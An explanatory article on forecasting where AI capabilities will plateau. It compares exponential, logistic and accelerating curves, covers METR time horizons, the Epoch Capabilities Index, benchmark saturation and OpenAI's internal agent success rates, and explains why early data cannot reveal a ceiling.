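# Forecasting where AI capabilities will end up, and why it is hard to judge while progress is under way

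## What is being forecast, and the shapes progress can take

Forecasting AI capabilities means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, mostly by extending measurements of what they can do now. These systems have improved quickly since about 2010 and are still improving. Governments, companies and researchers want to know how far the improvement will go and when it will end, but nobody currently knows.

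Most of the recent progress in AI has come from neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train a network by running it on a great deal of data and adjusting the parameters little by little until its output improves, rather than writing its rules by hand. The amount of calculation this takes is called training compute. For leading models, it has more than quadrupled every year since 2010, according to the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). Researchers compare models, or trained networks, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark is called saturated once the best models get nearly everything right, because it can no longer tell them apart. Scores then level off near 100%, whether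 or not the models are still improving.

### Pace, level and endpoint

Arguments about where AI is heading often mix up three questions: how fast capabilities are rising now, what level they will reach by a given date such as 2030, and at what level, called the endpoint, they will stop or nearly stop rising.

The pace of progress can be measured from existing evidence. A forecast for a given date also needs an assumption about how the pace will change before then. The endpoint depends on whatever eventually stops the rise, and past measurements may contain no information about that. A forecast of the endpoint also doesn't specify a date, so someone can be right about the level at which progress stops and wrong by decades about when.

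Passenger aircraft, an example from Hobbs and colleagues, show that the pace of progress can be known without knowing where it will end. Aircraft speeds rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag increases steeply near the speed of sound. An engineer with complete records in 1955 could have measured the pace very accurately and would probably have forecast speeds for 1957 closely. But past speeds alone didn't indicate that the plateau would be near 500 knots. Predicting that required aerodynamics and a view of what airlines would pay for, since supersonic flight was possible but impractical for carrying passengers.

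Anyone who forecasts AI today is in the same position as the engineer in 1955, who was judging the curve while progress was still under way. Forecasters see the curve only up to the present, and the recent surprises and disappointments of their own period shape what they take to be normal.

### Three curves

Let y be capability on some measure, y₀ its value today and t the time from now. The simplest curve is the exponential trend, growth by a constant factor per unit of time:

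y = y₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here d is the doubling time. The curve has no ceiling, and it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor.

A logistic curve, also called a sigmoid or S-curve, starts out the same way and then bends:

y = K / (1 + (K/y₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

K is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never passes. Absolute growth is fastest at the inflection point, where y is half of K, and after that each year adds less than the one before. The proportional growth rate equals the exponential's rate multiplied by (1 − y/K), so a quantity at 1% of its ceiling grows only 1% more slowly than a true exponential. That gap is hard to detect in noisy early data.

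Growth can also speed up, with each doubling taking less time than the last. If every doubling is shorter than the previous one by the same percentage, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time T, and the curve is

y = y₀ / (1 − t/T)^k

where k depends on how quickly the doublings shorten. Mathematicians call this kind of growth hyperbolic. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, included a simple hyperbola among the eight curves it fitted to capability data for *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). No real quantity becomes infinite, so any hyperbolic trend has to break before T. Milder kinds of acceleration never reach infinity at a finite date.

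All three curves in the table start at 1, with a first doubling time of one year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000. On the accelerating curve, each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, so T is ten years.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 96 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | about 39,700 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | no finite value |
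| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | – |

After two years the curves are within a tenth of one another. After five years the exponential and the logistic still differ by only 3%, although the logistic is halfway in time to its inflection point and will level off at 1,000, while the exponential has no upper limit.

### Two measures of general capability

So far y has had no unit. Most current arguments about AI progress use one of two measures to supply it, each of which puts models of very different strength on a single scale.

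METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks for it. The shortest took a person seconds (one asks which of four files is a shell script), while others, such as speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, took about eight hours. Skilled professionals worked on most of the tasks against the clock, and the researchers estimated times for the rest. AI systems then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally they fitted, for each system,

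p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task (a different t from the one in the curves above), β sets how sharply success falls with length, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The S-shape here describes success against task length. It implies nothing about whether progress over time has a ceiling.

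For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Those two points put β at about 1, which reduces the formula to p = h/(h + t). This gives a chance of success of about 33% on a two-hour task and about 11% on an eight-hour one. So a model with a 59-minute horizon still fails many shorter tasks and succeeds at some much longer ones. The horizon measures how long the tasks take a human, not how long the model works.

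Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for its o3 (2025), with a doubling time of 207 days over the whole period. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that by February 2026 METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to press figures from the update that Faisal (2026) relays in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks of about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue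 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Equal multiples of the horizon may also not be equally difficult, since Nguyen and Fithian (2026) calculate in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Epoch AI built the other measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by combining scores from many benchmarks, 41 in its current documentation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each model one number for its capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

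score = σ(α × (C − D))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For an invented benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2, the formula predicts scores of 31% and 79%. If the difficulty were 4, the predicted scores would be about 1% and 6%, too close to zero to separate the two models well.

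In practice, C, D and α have to be estimated from real scores. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores, for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and had a computer search for the values that reproduce them with the least error. Models that took more than one test make it possible to put those tests on a common scale. In Epoch AI's data, for instance, one version of GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock high-school mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. With enough overlaps of this kind, the method can compare two models that never took the same test. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary and the index has no maximum.

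The choice of measure affects which shape a forecaster sees. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relation holds, a steady yearly gain on the ECI means exponential growth in time horizon. Two commentators may then be describing the same models when one calls progress linear and the other calls it exponential.

### How wide the range is

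Hobbs and colleagues describe four classes of scenario for AI in 2030 and judge all four plausible. To make them concrete, they extrapolate time horizons at 50% success in several fields. For each class, the table gives their extrapolation rule, their result for software work, and the past technology they offer as an analogue.

| Scenario class | Rule for the time horizon | Software tasks, mid-2030 | Past analogue |
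|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | levels off at twice the 2025 value | 4 hours | speed of passenger aircraft |
| Progress slows | each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | doubling time stays the same | 24 days | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | each doubling is 10% faster | more than a month | cost of DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

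The days appear to be 24-hour days, because doubling about two hours every seven months until mid-2030 gives more than 500 hours, which is 21 days around the clock but over 60 working days. If so, the stalling and continuing cases differ by a factor of more than a hundred. On the OECD's own scale of human abilities, where 5 is roughly human level, systems stay at their late-2024 scores of 2 and 3 if progress stalls, reach 3 or 4 if it continues, and reach 5 on every cognitive ability if it accelerates.

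The slowing scenario has no ceiling, though it is easy to mistake for one that does. Under its rule, a quantity that starts with a one-year doubling time grows about 39-fold in ten years, compared with 1,024-fold under a steady exponential, and it keeps rising without limit. Evidence of a slowdown therefore does not establish an endpoint.

Hobbs and colleagues call the scenarios plausible but attach no probabilities to them. The experts they interviewed mostly expected levels matching the slowing or continuing cases, but all of them thought a wide range was possible and had little confidence in their own predictions. Hobbs and colleagues also give reasons to doubt a stall, chiefly that some useful new methods will probably turn up in five years and that larger training runs should bring at least small gains. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* is firmer and states without qualification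 in its key findings that capabilities will continue to increase.

On software tasks, AI has already passed the OECD's figure for a stall. The paper uses information up to October 2025, and four months later even the lower end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was above four hours. The working-week figure from November 2026 is close to the two days (48 hours) that the slowing scenario reaches only in 2030, though METR had by then added longer tasks to its test set. On this one measure, these results rule out a plateau at the 2025 level but not at a higher one, and Hobbs and colleagues say that rapid progress until 2027 could still end in a plateau. Flat results through 2030 would not show where capabilities will end up either, since some of the experts they consulted expect slow progress this decade and human-level systems in a later one.

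## Choosing what to measure

The results that rule out a plateau at the 2025 level come from one kind of measure, and other measures give very different impressions of the same generation of models. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got almost full marks on a benchmark of research mathematics and could complete software tasks that take a person about a working week. In October, OpenAI's internal agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, such as writing and running code) still failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A forecaster who looked only at the mathematics might conclude that progress was over, while one who looked only at the software tasks might see steep exponential growth, and one who looked only at the research tasks might see systems that are improving but unreliable.

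### Scores that flatten near 100%

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level problems. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%, or two or three problems. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

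The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems. If Tier 4 had the same share of faulty problems and no model could earn credit on them, a score of 5% on the old set would mean about 9% on the sound problems. That difference is small next to a rise of more than 90 points. Errors like these can still mislead someone looking for a plateau. If the answer key is wrong for one problem in ten, even a perfect model scores about 90%, so scores level off there because of the answer key.

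The formula behind the ECI, score = σ(α × (C − D)), shows how much difference in capability a saturated benchmark can hide. On the invented benchmark from the previous section, with difficulty 2 and slope 2, a model with capability 4 scores 98.2% and a model with capability 6 scores 99.97%. The capability gap between them is nearly twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Yet on a 43-problem test, the weaker model would get less than one problem wrong on average, and the stronger one almost none. Scores near 0% hide differences in the same way. Ho and colleagues note that models now pass through the range in between so quickly that a single benchmark covers only a short stretch of their history.

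Percentage points are also a poor unit inside that range. Solving the formula for capability gives

C = D + (1/α) × ln(score / (1 − score))

The fraction score / (1 − score) is the odds of success, so capability rises by the same amount each time the odds go up by the same factor. The table applies this to four gains on a benchmark with slope 2.

| Score before | Score after | Gain in points | Gain in capability |
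|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 | 0.35 |
| 96% | 98% | 2 | 0.36 |

In log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% is nearly as large as one from 10% to 20%. On a chart of raw scores, the first rise would be barely visible, and continued progress over the following months would look like a sudden breakthrough.

These equalities depend on the assumption that success follows this particular S-shaped formula. Without it, a benchmark ranks models fairly reliably but doesn't measure the distance between them. If most of a test's problems are about equally hard, a small improvement could move the score from 20% to 70%, and a much larger one afterwards might add only a few points. Judging whether progress is speeding up requires comparing distances, so anyone who does it from benchmark scores has assumed a scale, often without mentioning it.

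### Measures without a top

The time horizon has no built-in maximum, because a task can always be longer, but in practice it is limited by the tasks METR has managed to write and time. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Lee explains that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it solves, to set upper and lower bounds on the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little to set an upper bound, so the model's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. One new model's horizon therefore can't show whether the trend has sped up or slowed down in the past few months.

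For the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. At the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with about 3.4-fold at the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025.

Timing people on longer tasks takes more skilled work. METR typically collects about four human attempts at each task, so a task that takes a working week needs about 160 hours. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks in its earlier suite and relied on an expert's estimate for those. As AI systems' time horizons lengthen, a larger share of task times will probably be estimates.

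The ECI gives a similar pace, though the rate depends on which tests it includes. Epoch AI's version has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. A version that OpenAI built partly from its own internal tests has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. At about five points per doubling of the time horizon, these rates imply doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months. Over two years, the faster rate produces a horizon about twice as long as the slower one.

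METR also tested work that calls for judgement. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar is presumably lower than what METR's staff would find useful, since otherwise the two findings would conflict. A few verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

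One likely reason for the uneven results is reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model receives a reward when its output passes a check. It works best where a computer can do the checking, as in code and mathematics. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures concentrated in those two fields and warned that the speed-up may not extend to tasks with answers that are harder to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR's study of Anthropic also relied on easily checked tasks, so it may overstate the real gains. Time horizons could therefore keep doubling while progress is much slower in work that has no clear right answer.

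### Refitting the METR plot

METR's method assumes that every doubling of the human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian, a version of the method in which all systems share one slope is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α is the ability of the AI system and β is the slope. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a smooth curve that the data can bend as long as it never falls. In a more elaborate model they also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. They fitted both models to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. To compare them with the straight-line version, they divided the tasks into 79 families, fitted on four-fifths of the families and predicted the results on the rest, rotating until they had predicted every family. Both models came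 out ahead on all 12 scoring measures that they used.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for the AI systems than one that takes 3 minutes. A system whose horizon rose from 4 to 15 minutes may therefore have improved only a little. The estimates changed most for six systems of the GPT-4 era with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new values fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. The methods nearly agree for the strongest systems. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

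They also plotted the ability α directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, the points were almost identical to METR's (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's plot therefore tracks ability on these tasks well, but reading it in hours is less reliable.

The conversion into hours matters most for forecasts, because the data end at about 30 hours and the relation between human time and difficulty may change beyond that. If week-long and month-long tasks turned out to be about equally hard for AI, the horizon would jump across that range with little improvement in the models. If difficulty rose steeply instead, the horizon could stall while models kept getting better, and a forecaster might mistake the stall for the endpoint. Nguyen and Fithian also cite earlier studies of other kinds of work, which found only a weak link between human time and difficulty for video-understanding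 tasks and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

### Comparing benchmarks with work inside AI companies

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He objects to METR's small, unrepresentative group of human testers and its unrealistic tasks. METR itself has listed several ways in which its tasks differ from real ones. A computer can score all of them, none involves working with or against other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or have a high penalty for mistakes. Lee adds that workplace tasks often depend on other people and have goals that can change along the way.

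Until September 2026 there was little detailed data on how AI performs on the work that comes up inside a company. OpenAI began publishing such figures that month and extended them in November. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied greatly with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's examples with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The article also reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed the tasks they gave agents as the models improved.

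| Kind of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

METR's formula can turn OpenAI's success rates into rough time horizons. The calculation uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two length bands (on a logarithmic scale) and solves for the horizon h and the slope β in each month. These estimates are for comparison, and OpenAI did not publish them.

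| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third. Both are estimated from the same four success rates. Their growth differs because agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the fitted curve. The 80% figures are much weaker evidence, since they extend the curve to tasks of a few minutes from data on tasks of at least two hours. Even so, the choice between two common success thresholds can decide whether progress looks fast or slow.

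In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do. He estimates that the real tasks agents complete with 80% success are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. To compare these figures with the benchmark trend, he converts ECI scores into time horizons, counting each five-point gain as a doubling. This gives horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the real figures. The original AI 2027 scenario, the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, overshoots the real figures by more than 100-fold. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied.

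Part of the gap comes from how METR defines human time. Its figures describe a generally skilled programmer, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the particular field may finish the same task up to ten times faster. OpenAI's and Google's researchers are such experts. If the full factor of ten applied, the 33-fold gap would shrink to about 3 and the 41-fold gap to about 4. The comparison also relies on horizons that were inferred from ECI scores rather than measured directly. The longest 80% horizon that Naam takes from METR's own chart is 4 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Naam adjusted in the other direction by raising OpenAI's figure to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

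Exponential growth also closes large gaps quickly. A 100-fold gap is just under seven doublings, as Naam says, which would take two years at a doubling time of 3.6 months or nearly four at 207 days. On this view the charts are right about the direction of progress but a few years early. This holds only if performance on real work doubles about as fast as performance on benchmarks. At the five-month doubling time estimated above, performance on real work would take close to three years to rise 100-fold, and the benchmark horizon would have pulled further ahead by then. A constant gap would delay the date at which AI reaches a given level of real work, but if the gap keeps widening, real performance could level off much lower than the benchmarks suggest.

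The changing mix of tasks that OpenAI warns about makes it hard to tell whether the gap is really widening. Suppose agents succeed on 40% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones in March, and 70% of the tasks staff give them are easy. The overall success rate is 29.5%. By October the agents succeed on 70% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, so staff now give them hard tasks 70% of the time. The overall rate has risen by less than 6 points, to 35%, although success rose by 30 points on easy tasks and 15 on hard ones. The overall rate can also overstate progress, since staff who learn what agents are good at may stop giving them hopeless tasks. The published rates don't show which effect was larger at OpenAI, so without a fixed set of tasks, the speed of the rise there is weak evidence of how fast agents improved.

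In the company data, success on real tasks rose in the same months as benchmark results, which is hard to reconcile with Witkin's view that the METR plot is almost uninformative. The data also indicate that an agent with a benchmark horizon of a working week cannot yet reliably do even an afternoon of a researcher's work.

### What a system can do and what it changes

AI's economic effects can be measured separately from its capabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these effects are slow to follow gains in capability, because companies must first build useful products on a better model, and other organisations must then adopt those products and rearrange their work. They compare this with electricity, which took decades to raise factory output because owners first had to redesign their factories around it. If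 they are right, weak productivity figures are poor evidence that AI capabilities have reached a plateau, and a new benchmark record is poor evidence that the economy is about to change.

Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* makes a similar point about METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks that take skilled people about 16 hours. It argues that such results alone will not persuade American companies to hand over control.

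Cost matters too, but the time horizon leaves it out. METR has proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI system and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is the better value. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain, and later models may do better.

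Checking an agent's work also takes time. TechRadar reports that work at OpenAI that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes one hour, and the researcher has to redo every failed attempt from scratch. At the March success rate of 23%, using the agent takes 3.3 hours on average, longer than doing the task by hand. At October's 46%, it takes 2.6 hours and saves about 23 minutes. The agent saves time only when its success rate is above one third. Someone who tracked only time saved would have seen no benefit at first and then a fairly sudden one, even if the agent had improved steadily.

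## Fitting a curve to the data so far

A forecaster can fit a curve to several years of results on a measure and extend it, but the same results can support opposite conclusions about whether progress is slowing. Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) and found that growth had passed its inflection point in June 2025. Two months after their paper, Epoch AI compared eight curves on METR's horizons and three other measures and found that progress had sped up on most of them. A curve can fit an unfinished rise closely and still give almost no information about where the rise will end.

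### Why early data hide the ceiling

Take the exponential and logistic curves from the first section and call the exponential E. Substituting E into the logistic formula and rearranging gives

y / E = (1 − y/K) / (1 − y₀/K)

If the starting value is a tiny fraction of the ceiling K, the bottom of the fraction is almost 1, which leaves

y / E ≈ 1 − y/K

A logistic curve is 10% below the exponential when it has reached 10% of its ceiling, and 50% below when it has reached half. The table also shows how far off the inflection point is at each stage, in doubling times and in months, using METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

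| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Doubling times until the inflection point | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6.6 | 24 |
| 10% | 10% | 3.2 | 11 |
| 25% | 25% | 1.6 | 6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

At that pace, a quantity two years from its inflection point is only 1% below an exponential that never ends.

Real measurements are far too noisy to show a gap that small. METR's January 2026 estimate of GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes, with a 95% interval from 117 to 480 minutes. That result would contradict an exponential only if it had predicted more than 480 minutes. The estimate would then be more than 55% below the prediction, and an S-curve that far below an exponential would already be past its inflection point.

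More measurements reduce the noise, but the forecaster also has to estimate the exponential from the same data. If the forecaster measures the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 from the first section once a year from year 0 to year 7, without any error, the last value is 114, 11% below the exponential the curve started on. An exponential fitted to those eight points comes within 4% of every one of them. Its doubling time is 1.02 years instead of 1, so most of the bend appears in the fit as slightly slower exponential growth.

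With noise like GPT-5's and independent errors, it would take roughly 200 measurements over those eight years to tell the bend from an exponential known in advance, and roughly 1,300 to tell it from an exponential that has to be fitted. Nguyen and Fithian had 26 AI systems. Where the points lie also matters. John D. Cook's *Trying to fit a logistic curve* recommends a few points spread across the whole range rather than many at one end, but a forecaster in the middle of a rise has points from only one end.

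METR's errors aren't independent either, since every model attempts the same tasks. An error that raises all horizons by the same factor doesn't change the curve's shape, but one that grows with the horizon can create a bend or hide one. METR (2026) described several errors of this kind in March. Its fitting procedure had included a term that inflated the horizons of strong models, and removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. The longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated, because the highest of a set of noisy estimates tend to be too high. One attempt to correct for this cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, with an uncertainty range from no cut to 60%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the tasks it has made public. A logistic curve at a fifth of its ceiling is 20% below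 its exponential, so these corrections are as large as the bend a forecaster would look for, and they affect the models where it would appear.

### When the damping is invisible

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that even perfect measurements may not be enough. They write S-shaped growth in a general form:

growth per unit of time = r × H(y) × y

Here r is the early growth rate and H(y) is the damping term, which falls from 1 to 0 as y rises to the ceiling, K. In a logistic curve, H falls linearly with y, as H = 1 − y/K. The curve has only three unknowns, so three exact measurements determine all of it, including the ceiling.

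But damping need not set in this way. In one of the paper's alternatives, H stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half its ceiling and only then starts to fall. Sandberg and colleagues plot such curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and the curves coincide until each gets close to its ceiling. While y is below half the ceiling, a forecaster could not tell which curve y is following, even with infinitely many perfect measurements. A forecaster who assumes a logistic curve anyway will get a definite ceiling from the data, but only because of that assumption.

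A simulated epidemic gives a less artificial example. A tenth of the population belongs to one group and the rest to another, and the groups differ in immunity and incubation time. Two simulations with quite different settings produce the same case numbers for 18 days and then diverge sharply. The same can happen with the spread of a new technology, because the early figures come entirely from enthusiasts and contain no information about the majority if the majority behaves differently. AI may have a similar split. If work that a computer can't easily check follows different rules from code and mathematics, the results so far contain little information about it.

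Sandberg and colleagues also tested how well a forecaster does when the curve really is logistic. They took a curve with a ceiling of 1, sampled it at five moments before its inflection point and added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The true values at those moments run from 0.007 to 0.27, and the first three are smaller than the typical error. They then estimated the ceiling with a Bayesian method, which starts by treating a range of values as equally likely, then reweights them by how well each explains the data. Over 500 repetitions, the estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied the correct rate.

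Those averages are less reassuring than they look. The true ceiling was 1, the midpoint of the starting range of 0 to 2, so a forecaster who learned nothing from the data would also have estimated 1. The range also kept every estimate within twice the true ceiling, whereas nobody knows the ceiling for AI to within a factor of two. The researchers add that a single trial is far more uncertain than an average of 500.

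In another simulation, a logistic curve was refitted repeatedly as cases in an epidemic accumulated. Until the real inflection point, at about time 20, the fits kept putting the inflection point near the date of the forecast. Because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, early estimates of the ceiling also tend towards twice the current level.

Random error probably explains part of the pattern. If the last few points happen to be a little low, the best-fitting curve is one that bends now. If they happen to be high, the best fit has a ceiling so distant that the forecaster reports no bend. The bends that forecasters report will therefore tend to be recent.

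The bias has affected real forecasts. A peer-reviewed paper published in July 2020 predicted that Covid-19 would peak in late October of that year and infect 14.12 million people in all. By September 2021 the number of cases was at least ten times as high. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Later forecasts kept putting the peak in the near future while production went on rising. Oil forecasters had decades of data and good reason to believe in a ceiling, since the amount of oil is finite, but they still couldn't tell where it was.

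The main remedy that Sandberg and colleagues offer is knowing what limits the growth. An epidemiologist, for example, has an upper limit before seeing any data, because a disease can't infect more people than there are. Without such knowledge, Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound. But if damping is already strong when y is small, the estimate is more likely to be an upper bound, and early data may not show which case applies.

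### A logistic fit to METR's horizons

Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to 15 models that METR had classed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They used the horizons METR had measured on its original suite. Kwa and colleagues had reported that a logistic fit would put the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues put it on 6 June 2025. Their curve also fits the data much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27.37 against 339.93. The square roots of these errors give a typical miss of about 5 minutes for their curve and 18 minutes for METR's.

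They do not state a ceiling, but it can be estimated because the curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection date, in early June 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks earlier, and a curve with such small errors must pass close to that value. The fitted value at the inflection date was therefore probably between 100 and 120 minutes, which would make the ceiling 200 to 240 minutes. On this curve, the best AI systems would never reach a 50% horizon much beyond four hours.

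Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month that the paper appeared, and METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* notes that the next model released after the analysis did not fit the curve. Some of the difference comes from a change in METR's task suite. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has two series, one on the original suite for models up to November 2025 and a current one on a larger suite. On the larger suite, GPT-5's time horizon is 214 minutes, which is about the curve's implied ceiling, although GPT-5 is one of the 15 models to which Ge and colleagues fitted the curve.

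If the new suite doubled every horizon, which is a generous assumption for the fit, the ceiling would be seven or eight hours. That is inside METR's wide interval for Opus 4.6. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours, is twice as high, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours on that suite unreliable. METR's November 2026 figure of about a working week leaves little doubt that the fit put the ceiling too low.

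The exponential that Ge and colleagues disputed was also too low. Starting from o3's 110 minutes and doubling every 207 days, it gives about 5 hours for February 2026 and 10 hours for September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Allowing for the change of suite narrows the gap but probably doesn't close it.

The logistic curve's error is small partly because Ge and colleagues squared the error in minutes, which makes long horizons count far more than short ones. Giving GPT-2 a horizon of 200 seconds instead of 2 would count as much as missing o3's 110 minutes by 3%. The few models from 2025 therefore largely determine the fit. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts the same at 2 seconds as at 2 hours. The logistic curve's score of 27.37 therefore measures the same quantity that Ge and colleagues minimised to fit it, whereas METR fitted its exponential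 to a different one. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

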